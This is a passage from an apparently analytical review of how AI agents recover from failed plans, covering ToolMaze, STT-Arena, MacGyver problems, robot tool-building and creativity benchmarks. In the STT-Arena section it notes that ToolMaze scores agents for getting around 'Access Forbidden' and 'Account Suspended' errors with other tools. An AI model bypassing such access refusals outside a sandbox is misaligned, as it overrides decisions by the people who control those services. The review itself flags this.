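If the agent books courier B for three o'clock instead and keeps everything else, it removes one action and adds one, a distance of 2. If it can also book taxis and edit the calendar, it could instead book a taxi, clear the user's afternoon, and ask the user to take the document there. This plan has only three steps, but the agent removes five actions and adds three, a distance of 8. Reception would be waiting for a driver who won't come, the receiving office would expect a courier, and the user would have to leave the building. Telling them about the change would take further messages that the three-step plan doesn't include.

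Saetti and Scala give an example in which the shorter of two new plans is less stable. An agent on a grid is walking to a key when it meets a wall. The shortest new route takes six moves and has a distance of 11 from the original plan. A detour that rejoins the old route takes eight moves but has a distance of only 7.

The formula gives every step the same weight, so dropping a step that three people have acted on adds no more to the distance than dropping one that nobody has heard of. If the agent had not yet sent any messages, the taxi plan would still have a distance of 8, but hardly anyone would mind. Nebel and Koehler similarly concluded that keeping as much of a plan as possible makes sense only if abandoning planned steps has a drawback. Such drawbacks are common where people and machines plan together. MAPGEN, a planning program for NASA's Mars rovers, followed a rule of changing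 the plan as little as possible.

### ToolMaze

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested how well language-model agents recover with the tools they have. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, appeared in June 2026. It has 270 simulated tools modelled on real ones, for jobs such as looking up a share price or booking a flight. Language models combined these into 400 tasks, 100 at each of four levels:

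- a single chain of tools with no alternatives;
- a chain in which another tool, or several simpler ones, can do the job of one tool;
- a chain in which one series of tools can do the job of another series;
- a longer task, with eleven tools on average, that combines several such alternatives.

Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 runs per agent. An open fault produces an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". A silent fault produces an answer in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock, or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. Either kind can be temporary or permanent. If the fault is temporary, a second call works. If it is permanent, the agent has to find another route, or stop if there is none.

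Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the silent faults obvious enough to spot with common sense. Agents that missed these faults had enough information to detect them, and would probably miss subtler faults in real tools more often.

The benchmark has three measures. Task success is the share of runs that end correctly. The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent met the fault. It is the share of those runs in which the agent retried, switched or stopped as it should have, even if it later failed the task. Recovery cost measures wasted effort. If three calls would have been enough after the fault and a successful agent made six, the run scores 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. A failed run scores 1, but any run in which the agent never reaches the fault scores 0, so an agent can look efficient by failing before it gets there.

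Each agent worked under an ordinary prompt and under one that warned of tool failures. The task success of four of the nine models, in percent, was as follows, with the figure under the warning after the arrow:

| Model | No fault | Open, temporary | Open, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 75.5 | 27 → 39.5 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6 → 25.25 |
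| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30 → 42.5 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9 → 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75 | 68 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12 → 25.5 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.5 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9 |

Silent faults reduced success by far the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the tasks when its tools worked and about 6 percent when one of them returned nonsense. Agents also did better when they had a simple substitute than in single chains, which offered no alternative. When a tool failed openly and permanently, Claude succeeded in 55 percent of the tasks with a simple substitute but in only 6 percent of the single chains, where the right response was to stop. No model succeeded in more than 9 percent of those chains under the ordinary prompt, which told agents to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping. These instructions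 may partly explain the low scores.

Zhu and colleagues describe recovery as a bottleneck that neither larger models nor prompting addresses. Their figures contradict the claim about prompting. Claude lost 28 percentage points to open temporary faults and regained 26.5 when the prompt warned of failures. Claude evidently could retry a failed call, but often didn't without the warning. The warning helped less with silent faults, where Claude lost about 71 points and regained 19 to 22. Gemini regained more than half of its loss on silent temporary faults, while MiniMax regained nothing. A fairer conclusion is that a warning nearly eliminates the loss from open temporary faults for some models but leaves most agents failing on silent faults.

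Besides making agents alert, the warning included instructions to check whether a tool's output made sense, and to stop and report if no approach was left. Stopping and reporting is what counts as success on a single chain with a permanent fault. Those chains account for about half of Gemini's improvement on silent permanent faults but only about an eighth of Claude's, so most of Claude's gain came from finding another route.

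The claim about larger models rests on six models with public weights. Among these, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 more points of task success when there were no faults, but only about 5 more points in the recovery rate. The models come from four developers and differ in many ways besides size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of further increases in size.

### STT-Arena

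In ToolMaze, a tool breaks but nothing else changes, whereas STT-Arena, by Hui and colleagues, changes the world while the agent is working. In one example, insulin is being delivered to a clinic that cuts its opening hours after the vehicle has left. The agent must cancel the delivery, find a faster vehicle and plan a direct route. Of the 227 tasks, 197 have a solution, and in the other 30 the agent should recognize that there is none and tell the user.

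The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35.4 percent of all tasks: 42 percent of the easy ones, 31 percent of the medium, 24 percent of the hard and 52 percent of the impossible. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about two points of it overall. Even when Hui and colleagues gave models eight attempts at each task and counted a single success as enough, no model reached 50 percent. Agents did worse when they had no simulated user to question.

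Agents recognized impossible tasks in STT-Arena far more often than they stopped correctly in ToolMaze. The scoring may explain some of the difference. STT-Arena only requires the agent to recognize the problem and say so, whereas an agent in ToolMaze fails if it notices a permanent fault but still calls the next tool.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three common mistakes. Some agents kept following the old plan after the world had changed, such as by repeatedly requesting a blocked route. Others noticed the failure but misjudged its cause, treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. Others changed the plan but never checked the result. One of these moved supplies to where they were needed without checking whether there were enough. A monitor that compared the current state with everything the goal requires could catch the first and third mistakes,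 but not the misjudged cause.

ToolMaze cannot detect that mistake either. Its permanent faults include "Access Forbidden" and "Account Suspended", and an agent scores by using another tool to get around them. That is harmless in a simulation where the agent may use every tool, but elsewhere a refusal may be a decision the agent should respect.

Training can improve recovery. Hui and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on examples with the three mistakes removed, then used reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 10.6 to 27.2 percent. In the detailed results it trails all five closed models tested, although Hui and colleagues write in the abstract that it outperforms frontier models. The 30 impossible tasks account for more than two fifths of its gain, but its scores on the solvable tasks rose too, so it didn't simply learn to give up.

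The low scores may be partly due to flaws in the test. A language model wrote the tasks, and three people checked the final set. In the published insulin example, the user wants the delivery before eight o'clock, but any delivery before ten passes the checklist. The clinic closes at noon in one file and at ten in another. If many tasks contain errors like these, they will cause some of the agents' failures. Both benchmarks date from mid-2026, and their scores are for models of that time.

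### Why these recoveries are not improvisation

An agent can do well on either benchmark without improvising. ToolMaze includes every alternative in the agent's tool list and fixes the full set of valid routes before any agent runs. Finding one under pressure may be difficult, but it is still repair or replanning. An agent that invented a route outside that set would get no credit.

STT-Arena leaves slightly more room for improvisation because, on solvable tasks, programs check the final state and not how the agent reached it. An agent might succeed by using a tool in a way that nobody intended, but the benchmark has no measure that would distinguish this from any other success.

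When the goal can't be reached with the known tools, both benchmarks count stopping as the correct answer. To continue, an agent would need domain extension, which means adding a state, an action or an effect to its domain model.

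## Problems that cannot be solved with what the system knows

When a complete planner finds no plan, it can't determine whether the goal is impossible or its domain model is missing something. Some tasks in the ToolMaze benchmark were impossible by design, so stopping was the right response to them. Outside a benchmark, an agent that stops may be giving up on a problem it could solve.

*The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) formally defines the solvable case and calls it a MacGyver problem. It proposes testing machines with such problems as a practical alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In one example, a person whose only suit is covered in lint has no lint remover, so they wind duct tape backwards onto its roll, sticky side out, and roll it over the suit.

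### The world and the agent's model

The account has three levels, each of them a planning domain with its own states, actions and transitions:

- The universe contains everything that any agent at all could perceive or do.
- A world is the part of the universe open to one kind of agent, given its sensors and its means of acting.
- The agent's subdomain is the part of its world that it is aware of at a given moment. This is its domain model.

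A robot arm with a camera can use a coin to turn a screw, so this action belongs to its world even if no action in its model involves coins. Hearing a faint noise is outside the world of a robot without a microphone.

Let *R*_W(*s*₀) be the set of states that the agent could reach from its starting state *s*₀ using everything in its world, and *R*_M(*s*₀) the set that it can reach using only its model. A goal *g* poses a MacGyver problem if

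*g* ⊆ *s* for some *s* in *R*_W(*s*₀), but for no *s* in *R*_M(*s*₀).

The printed definition has "for all" where it should have "for some", as the surrounding text makes clear. Read literally, it would require the goal to hold in every state that only the world contains, which would exclude both of the paper's worked examples.

To solve the problem, the agent needs a domain extension that adds the missing part of its world to the model. It can get one by observing something, taking advice or examining its own abilities. Sarathy and Scheutz define an "insightful strategy" as a series of actions and a set of changes to the model, after which the goal is reachable in the model. An ordinary planner can then plan the remaining steps. The strategy includes actions because the agent may have to try things before it knows how to reach the goal. The definition is broader than the name suggests, since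 an agent that accidentally knocks a towel over a block and notices what this makes possible also has an insightful strategy.

### The towel and the coin

In the first worked example, a towel is at location L1 and a block is at L2, and the agent has to get the block to L3. Its model records where each object is, which location the agent is near, and whether it is touching or holding something. Its five actions are reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, which it would normally perform in that order. But this time the agent must move the block without touching it. Lifting requires touching and carrying requires holding, so no sequence of these actions can achieve the goal.

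The solution is to cover the block with the towel and push both to L3. It requires two additions to the model:

- a predicate *covered*(*o*₁, *o*₂), which is true when one object covers another;
- an action *push*(*o*, *l*₁, *l*₂), which slides an object from one location to another.

The agent needs to know about both pushing and covering. If it can only push, it has to touch the block, and if it only knows about covering, it has no way to move what is under the towel. Its model would also need to state that pushing a towel moves whatever is under it, which Sarathy and Scheutz do not spell out. The agent could already carry the towel to L2, but its model could represent the result only as two objects in the same place.

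In the other, more practical example, a screw sits loosely in two blocks and the agent has to tighten it, but the screwdriver is missing. The agent has pliers and a hammer, as well as a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape. In its model, only a tool can engage a fastener, and a coin is not a tool. Here the extension loosens an existing action by changing *reachAndEngage*(*t*, *f*), where *t* must be a tool, to *reachAndEngage*(*o*, *f*), where *o* can be any object. The agent can now plan to turn the screw with the coin.

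If the screw sits in a recess, the coin will not reach it. The agent can then loosen *grab*(*t*, *f*), the action of gripping a fastener with a tool, so that the pliers can grip the coin. But the same change also allows a plan that turns the screw with the mug, so the resulting plans are guesses and the agent has to test each one.

Whether this is a MacGyver problem depends on small details of the model. In the part that Sarathy and Scheutz print, an agent holding the pliers could grip the screw directly, and a gripped screw counts as ready to tighten, so an ordinary plan would work without the coin. The only obstacle is a rule that the agent can pick up a tool only to use it on a fastener the tool was designed for, which presumably excludes pliers. But the same rule prevents the agent from picking up the pliers to hold the coin, so the recessed screw requires one more change than the paper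 mentions.

### How hard such a problem is to recognize

Sarathy and Scheutz prove that, given full descriptions of both the world and the model, it is decidable whether a problem is a MacGyver problem, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer. There are finitely many states, so one can search the model for a plan and then search the world. The problem is a MacGyver problem if the first search fails and the second succeeds.

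They also state that the question is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, so no method can solve every instance quickly. Ordinary planning is equally hard when its descriptions contain variables, because an action such as "put any object on any other" stands for many specific actions. The PSPACE results for replanning and repair apply to descriptions that list every fact separately.

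The proof that the question is this hard contains an error. It takes any ordinary planning problem, uses its domain as the agent's model, and builds a larger world by adding a state in which the goal holds, with actions that lead there from every other state. The goal is always reachable in this new world, so the new problem is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original has no plan. The paper claims the opposite, that it is a MacGyver problem if and only if the original has a plan.

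The theorem still holds, because the construction shows that a procedure for recognizing MacGyver problems could also be used to recognize planning problems that have no solution. EXPSPACE is closed under complement, so a procedure that decides whether a plan exists can also decide whether none exists by swapping "yes" and "no" at the end. Recognizing unsolvable planning problems is therefore EXPSPACE-complete too, and recognizing MacGyver problems is at least as hard.

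These results are about the worst case, and small problems can be easy. An agent faces a different difficulty because it has no description of its world to search. It may be able to prove that its own model contains no plan, but it has to decide how long to look for an extension to that model without knowing whether one exists.

### Creative problem solving

Gizzi and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers agents that learn by trial and error. In it, an agent starts with a set *C* of concepts, meaning states and actions, that is too small for the goal and arrives at a new set

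*C*′ = *f*(*C*),

where *f* stands for whatever method the agent uses to change its concepts, and *C*′ contains something that *C* did not. For the robot that had to leave a room with the lights off, *C*′ adds the action of pushing the box onto the switch, with the effect that the switch is pressed.

This definition and the MacGyver problem cover much the same situations, but they differ on where the extension may come from. If the user tells the courier agent that a colleague is travelling to the receiving office, Sarathy and Scheutz would count that as a domain extension, because the agent's domain model has grown. Gizzi and colleagues require the agent to discover the new concept by manipulating those it already has. That is closer to improvisation, in which the agent works out the solution itself. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because *f* can be any function, but it does draw attention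 to the methods, which the earlier paper describes in little detail.

An older definition, by Olteţeanu, is based on affordances, the actions that an object's properties make possible, whether or not anyone made the object for them. For instance, a mug affords scooping. On this definition, a creative problem solver uses an object that its memory does not list as a tool for the purpose, or makes one from other objects. Robots have learned to do both, but Gizzi and colleagues find the definition too narrow because it leaves out new actions and states of the environment.

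### Substituting and building tools

In *Tool Substitution with Shape and Material Reasoning Using Dual Neural Networks*, Shrivatsav, Nair and Chernova (2019) gave a robot an action, such as "hit" or "scoop", and ten objects to choose from. A camera recorded each object's shape, and a handheld spectrometer measured how its surface reflected different wavelengths of light, to help identify its material. Neural networks scored how well the shape matched those of normal tools for the action, and how well the spectrometer reading matched those of suitable materials. The program ranked the objects by the product of the two scores.

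Each of the 36 test sets contained ten objects, only one of them suitable. The robot ranked that object first in 53 percent of the sets, compared with 28 percent when it used only shape and 22 percent when it used only material. It ranked the object among the top five in 86 percent of the sets, compared with 58 percent when it used only material. The paper gives 14 percent as the figure for a random ranking, but chance alone should put the suitable object in the top five half the time. The 86 percent is still far above chance, but the 58 percent is barely above it. Sensor errors caused some mistakes, such as ranking a closed metal can second for scooping because reflections made it look hollow.

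Building a tool is harder, because ten objects give 90 ordered pairs of a working end and a handle. Nair, Balloch and Chernova (2019), in *Tool Macgyvering*, demonstrated tool construction on a physical robot, to their knowledge for the first time. Their program considered only geometry, so it could choose foam for the head of a hammer. Nair, Shrivatsav and Chernova (2020), in a later paper also called *Tool Macgyvering*, added materials. The procedure is as follows:

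1. Score every single object by its shape and material.
2. Score every pair by shape, material and whether the parts can be joined. One part can pierce the other, grip it or attach to it by a magnet.
3. Rank the single objects and the pairs in one list.
4. Pick up or build the best candidate and try the action with it.
5. If it fails, go on to the next.

Nair and colleagues tested tool construction on 60 sets of ten objects, each with one combination that people had judged suitable. The program found it in 58 sets (97 percent), compared with 60 and 27 percent for two earlier versions. The suitable combination ranked about sixth out of roughly 100 on average, so a robot working down the list would often make several useless tools first. One of the tools was a screwdriver made from a coin held in pliers, as in the thought experiment.

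In another test, the program chose between a single object and a built tool, and agreed with human judges in 25 of 30 cases. It used only physical properties, and Nair and colleagues say it should also account for effort and risk.

The designers supplied much of what the robot needed, including the materials that suit each action, the objects that can pierce or grip, and the movement for testing each tool. The robot itself chose the objects. These experiments are old and don't indicate what current robots can do.

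### Learning a missing action by exploration

Scoring objects doesn't help if the model lacks an action. Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020), in *SPOTTER*, let an agent find one by trial and error. In their simulated puzzle, a key opens a locked door, but a ball lies in front of it. The planner knows how to put things down, but its model leaves open whether the thing will then block something else. It therefore cannot count on a clear door, and finds no plan. Their program, SPOTTER, then does the following:

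1. Explore with basic movements, at random to begin with.
2. After each movement, check whether the planner can now find a plan.
3. Once it can, for instance because the ball has ended up elsewhere, work backwards from the goal to find the facts that the plan needs. These become the effects of the missing action.
4. Learn a reliable way to bring those facts about, using reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to success.
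5. Work out the conditions from which this succeeds, and make them the preconditions.
6. Add the action to the model.

The third step is the same backward calculation that a monitor uses to find out what the rest of a plan requires.

The agent learned to move the ball out of the way within 20,000 attempts. In the next puzzle, where it had to reach a far corner of the room behind the door, it used the new action without further learning. Programs that relied on reinforcement learning alone needed 800,000 to a million attempts. But the learned action depended on the room's layout and would be useless if someone moved the door by one square.

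Sometimes an action in the system's model stops working. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a game modelled on Minecraft. The agent needs rubber to make a pogo stick, and after a sudden change it can get rubber only by placing a tap in front of a new kind of tree. When the usual action fails, the RAPid-Learn agent explores, favouring new objects, new actions and the action that failed. It gets a reward for reaching a state from which the old plan can continue, and a penalty for making the goal impossible, for example by using up its materials.

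On the rubber task, the best version needed about 28,500 steps on average and then succeeded 95 percent of the time. Two methods that transferred earlier training to the changed game never reached a stable solution. However, the game provided both the tree and the action of placing a tap, so the agent only had to learn how to use that action.

Both results are old, but a newer system still needs a lot of practice. In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) rewarded a simulated robot arm for reaching states that it had predicted badly. The system could also plan with actions it had never performed, so if it had picked up an apple, it could plan to pick up an orange. The arm had to put a can in a bin after changes to its environment, such as a locked door in the way. Replanning alone and reinforcement learning alone never succeeded within 500,000 steps. The combined system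 adapted to all five changes, but needed tens of thousands of steps.

An agent can explore by trial and error if it has a simulator or can reset the world after each attempt. The courier agent has three hours and one document, so it cannot make thousands of wrong bookings to find out who can carry a letter. Such exploration can extend a model, but without a good simulator it is much too slow to count as working out a solution while acting.

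### Proposing extensions with a language model

A language model can suggest an extension without any practice, since it has read about a great many objects and what people do with them. Some of its suggestions will be wrong, so the system has to check them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, built a system called HUME that combines a language model with a classical planner on a household robot:

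1. The language model turns the request into a formal goal, and HUME identifies the objects and predicates in the goal that the robot's model lacks.
2. The language model proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps, such as that a certain button turns on the kitchen light. Each comes with a condition for checking it, such as being in the kitchen.
3. The planner makes a plan that includes the checks. Relying on an unchecked hypothesis adds a large penalty to a plan, so the checks tend to come early.
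4. The robot carries out the plan, and either its object detector or a model that interprets images judges whether each hypothesis was true.
5. True hypotheses enter the robot's model. If one is false, the language model proposes others in light of the result.

In one trial, the robot had to turn off the living-room light and found two switches. It pressed one, drove to the living room, saw that the light was still on, and then tried the other, which worked. In another trial, it had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. It assumed each press of a button would add ten seconds, saw the display go up by five, and corrected its model.

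In simulation, Xiao and colleagues found that planners that couldn't extend their model consistently failed. Planners that accepted a language model's suggestions as facts did better, and those that checked them first did best. Checking also helped on a real robot, in five household tasks with three trials each. The researchers repeated failed movements and corrected the scene by hand when the robot dropped an object, so these trials measured planning rather than the robot's dexterity.

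HUME can add only concepts that the request itself contains, such as the light in a request to turn off a light. A request to move a block without touching it doesn't mention covering, so HUME could not add the predicate that solves the towel problem. Xiao and colleagues also deliberately kept the language model from declaring a task impossible, because it might give up too early. If neither switch controlled the light, the robot would go on testing new ideas until it reached its limit on attempts. They also acknowledge that the system may be too optimistic when a decision is risky. HUME used GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025. A newer model would probably make better suggestions, but these limits come from the system around it.

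### Whether the agent makes anything new

Sarathy and Scheutz treat the world as fixed before the agent begins. Covering and pushing were therefore possible in it from the start, which revives the objection that a machine only searches. Judging novelty by what the agent had represented answers that objection, but a fixed world is still a problem because the world depends on the agent's means of acting, and tools change those. A robot whose gripper cannot reach a screw can turn it with pliers holding a coin. Either the world grows when the robot builds this tool, or it already contained everything the robot could do with anything it could ever build.

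The proofs require the second reading because they compare two fixed descriptions. Nobody could write such a description for a kitchen, because it would have to settle which tools are possible and which predicates belong to the world. A towel over a block covers it, hides it and keeps it warm, and there is no obvious end to the predicates that could apply.

Researchers can apply the definition exactly in constructed worlds such as SPOTTER's grid, where they can show that the planner had no plan and that a solution existed. In an office, the practical way to show that a problem was a MacGyver problem is to solve it. The experiments also provide little evidence about problems without a prearranged solution. In the tool-building tests, for instance, people made sure that each set contained exactly one working combination.

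### What a language model already knows

Identifying a MacGyver problem also requires knowing what the agent's current model includes and what it doesn't. A language model has very probably read that a coin can turn a screw, but it is unclear whether that fact counts as part of its current model.

If the agent's model includes everything the right question could elicit from the language model, the missing screwdriver is not a MacGyver problem, and few household problems are. If it includes only the text the agent is working from, almost every problem is one, and an agent extends its domain just by remembering that taxis exist. HUME avoids this ambiguity by keeping the robot's model in files, separate from what the language model has read. Adding the effect of a switch extends the domain in those files, but for the system as a whole it may be only recall.

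When a plan fails, recalling a known solution is often good enough. The user with a loose screw doesn't care whether the agent worked out how to use the coin or remembered it. But success with a well-known trick is weak evidence that the agent will solve a problem for which it has no solution to recall. Sarathy and Scheutz published the pliers-and-coin solution in 2017, so a current model may have been trained on that too.

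A more useful way to draw the boundary is by what the agent considers when it plans without a hint. Before anything goes wrong, one could ask the courier agent to list every way of getting the document across town. If the list includes a colleague who is travelling there, choosing the colleague after the booking fails is replanning. If the agent thinks of the colleague only after the failure, it has extended the model it was using. The test is imperfect because the list depends on the wording of the question and how long the agent may think, so for a language model the boundary is a matter of degree.

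## How well current AI systems improvise, and how thin the evidence is

Most of the evidence about improvisation by language models comes from puzzles about everyday objects. The model reads a description of a problem and the available objects, and has to find an unusual use for one of them. No plan has failed when the puzzle begins, so the scores are some evidence of whether a model can find such a solution, but very little evidence of whether an agent would find one halfway through a task.

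### Household puzzles and escape rooms

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,683 of these puzzles. GPT-4 wrote them in three rounds, first describing a simple problem, then adding a detail that ruled out the obvious solution, and finally adding objects that were probably of no use. People judged 1,306 of the puzzles solvable. For 82 percent of those, an efficient solution meant using something in a way it was not designed for. Unlike formal MacGyver problems, the puzzles don't describe what the solver already knows.

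In one puzzle, a hotel guest wants to warm up a leftover pizza without a microwave. The guest has an iron, an electric kettle, foil and a hairdryer, and the iron must not touch the pizza. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with steam from the kettle. A human participant suggested wrapping it in foil and ironing it, which the researchers considered more efficient.

Seven models and 252 people in the United Kingdom answered a sample of 323 puzzles, with each person taking up to five. A randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1 percent of the time. Most of the models scored 35 to 42 percent. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did best but still scored below the human figure.

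People and models failed in different ways. People tended either to solve a puzzle well or to fail completely, often because they lacked specialist knowledge. One participant gave up on keeping aphids off some flowers, while GPT-4 suggested garlic water. GPT-4's answers were more often partly wrong or needlessly laborious. On average it was slightly better than individual people at producing a correct solution, but it rarely recognized when a puzzle had none. Much of the human lead therefore came from knowing when to stop, which the agents in ToolMaze also did poorly.

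Tian and colleagues also analysed 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions. The most common error, at 42.4 percent, was using a tool in a way that could not work, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. When they told GPT-4 to check each step and revise the bad ones, infeasible solutions fell by 9.7 percentage points, but Claude 2 and Llama 2 did not benefit.

Nobody carried out any of these solutions. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) lets the model act, though only in a text game. The player is locked in and has to collect objects, combine them, enter codes and use objects on other objects, and the game reports what happens. One puzzle requires soap to loosen a rusty zipper. In another, the player grinds chalk with a pestle, blows the powder over a mirror to reveal a fingerprint, and lifts the print with tape. The 36 games include three versions of each set of puzzles, which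 differ in how much they reveal. A player who makes no progress for 50 actions gets a hint.

| Player | Hints per game | Actions per game |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 4.3 | 258 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 |
| GPT-4o with two added routines | 5.0 | 453 |

The shortest solution takes about 108 actions on average. The two added routines are simple. One keeps a list of unsolved problems and of what has already failed. The other makes the model propose uses whenever it finds a new object or problem, and test the promising ones before it moves on. Together they halved the number of hints GPT-4o needed and brought it close to the human figure, although it still took far more actions than a person. Much of the gap therefore seems to have come from disorganized search rather than a lack of ideas. The larger models often had the right object but gave up after one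 cursory attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, was carrying the card that fitted a safe's slot, but it clicked on the safe once and left.

These models are far out of date, so the two studies are mainly useful for their designs and the kinds of mistakes they recorded.

### CreativityBench

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026 by a team that overlaps with EscapeBench's, is a much larger test that starts from a database of household objects instead of from puzzles. GPT-5.2 divided 3,816 objects into 26,238 parts, described each part's shape, material and condition, and listed six uses for it, for a total of about 157,000 affordances. One use is the part's normal function, and the other five are emergency uses, rated from 1 (hardly anyone would do this) to 5 (most people would). The object total counts different versions of the same object separately, such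 as a full vacuum-cleaner bag and an empty one. The settings give 50 objects for each of eight rooms, so the database describes about 400 distinct objects in several versions each.

Qian and colleagues built the tasks backwards, from the solution to the problem. The example they gave GPT-5.2 as a guide shows how:

1. Pick an affordance from the database. Here, a part of some object can put a little moisture on a surface.
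2. Write a situation that calls for it, without naming the object or the use. Here, a fabric jacket has a small stain from yesterday's lunch. The owner wants to treat just that spot before washing the jacket, but has no spray bottle or wet cloth.
3. Compare the chosen part with the other parts of the same object. If one of them would do the job better, start again with another affordance.
4. Add between 3 and 12 other objects, leaving out any that would do the job better than the stored answer.

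The model reads the situation and a description of every part of every object. It must then name one object, one of its parts, and how to use that part. In the jacket example, the part is apparently a sponge tip. A model that names the right object but a different part gets credit only for the object.

The full set has 14,280 tasks. The scores of the ten models, in percent, were as follows, with people's scores on a sample of 100 tasks in the last row:

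| Model | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3 | 21.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2 | 11.9 |
| Average of the models | 51.5 | 19.1 |
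| People | 45.0 | 14.6 |

The average score falls by 63 percent, from 51.5 to 19.1, when the model must name the right part as well as the right object. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often tell which object might help but not what about it makes the solution work. They also found that larger models did only slightly better than medium-sized ones, and telling models to reason step by step about parts and properties hardly changed the scores.

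The results can be read less harshly. An object has about seven parts, so random guessing would find the right object in roughly 14 percent of the tasks and the right part in about 2 percent. All ten models did far better than that. The ten people, who all had a scientific or technical background, did worse than nine of the ten models. Qian and colleagues attribute the people's lower scores to the effort of keeping so many written descriptions in mind, which is plausible. If so, the test cannot show that models lack an ability that people have.

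There may also be good answers besides the stored one. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated the feasibility of each proposed action from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2's actions averaged 4.4 when it had chosen the stored object and part, and 4.3 when it had chosen a different object. If those ratings are right, many of its answers that were marked wrong would have worked. Ratings for the weaker models' actions fell further, and the average for all ten models fell from 3.6 to 3.1. When Gemini compared the wrong answers directly with the stored ones, it preferred the stored answer more than 95 percent of the time, but its instructions included the reasons why the stored answer had won when the task was built, so its judgment was hardly independent.

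In addition, roughly a sixth of the tasks probably don't call for an unusual use. The researchers drew solutions about equally from all six ratings, and one of those ratings means the part is serving its normal function.

The results most relevant to agents are not the main scores but those from a variant with about 1,400 tasks, in which the model saw only the objects' names and had to request each description. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2 to 8.3 percent, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 24.9 to 7.0 percent. Most models requested fewer than three descriptions before answering. When GPT-5.2 got both object and part wrong, it had requested the right object's description in only 8 percent of cases. The models settled on an early idea and stopped looking. An agent whose courier has cancelled works under the same conditions, because it has no information about the travelling colleague until it opens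 the calendar.

### Pictures, and training on affordances

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, turns part of the database into 333 tasks with computer-generated pictures of a room, each object and each part. The model sees the room, requests closer views, and chooses when to answer. None of the eight models tested named both the right object and the right part in as many as 25 percent of the tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 24.0 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 19.2 percent. With 333 tasks, that gap could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that the smaller open model was better.

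In one task, damp hair and soap have clogged the narrow overflow slot of a sink, and the user wants to loosen them enough to rinse them out. The reference answer is the plastic comb that snaps onto an electric beard trimmer, because its teeth fit the slot and can rake out soft material. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the trimmer but proposed using its cutting blades, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B chose a razor blade. Picking the right part of the trimmer matters here because a blade shouldn't be used to clear wet hair from a sink.

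It is less convincing in another task, where a metal towel hook is pressing into a painted wall and the user wants to prevent a dent. The stored answer is to use the rubber pads on the ends of a shower-curtain rod. The untrained model suggested a microfibre towel. The researchers rightly object that a towel may bunch up or slip, but most people would probably try one first, because using the pads means taking down the shower curtain.

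Qian and colleagues then trained the two smaller Qwen models on 868 further tasks, which shared no scenes, objects or parts with the test. In the first stage, the models imitated good searches, in which the searcher keeps a list of what is left to inspect, looks at each promising part and compares the candidates at the end. In the second, they learned from pairs of responses to the same situation, one based on what the picture showed and the other fluent but misleading, for instance because it described a part as having a property that the part lacked.

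Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 15.6 to 41.7 percent and cut the turns it needed per task from 19 to 6. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 19.2 to 39.3 percent. Imitation alone brought the smaller model only to 20.4 percent, so most of its gain required the misleading examples. Both trained models far outscored GPT-5.4, which is many times larger. Language models that score low on this test can therefore improve with a fairly small amount of the right training.

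It is less clear what the models learned, because the training and test tasks come from the same database and follow the same rules about which answer is best. A model could improve by getting better at finding uses for objects, or by learning what sort of answer the database rates best. Testing the models on problems from another source, such as the household puzzles from 2023, would help distinguish these explanations.

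The two benchmarks also gave conflicting results on what makes a task hard. In the text version, models did better when the wrong objects had uses similar to the right one's, and Qian and colleagues suggest that such objects hint at the solution. In the picture version, similar objects made the models do worse. In text, tasks that relied on an object's common uses were easier than tasks that relied on rare ones, but this was not true in pictures. The explanations are reasonable, but they were fitted to the results afterwards.

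### Changes that nobody announces

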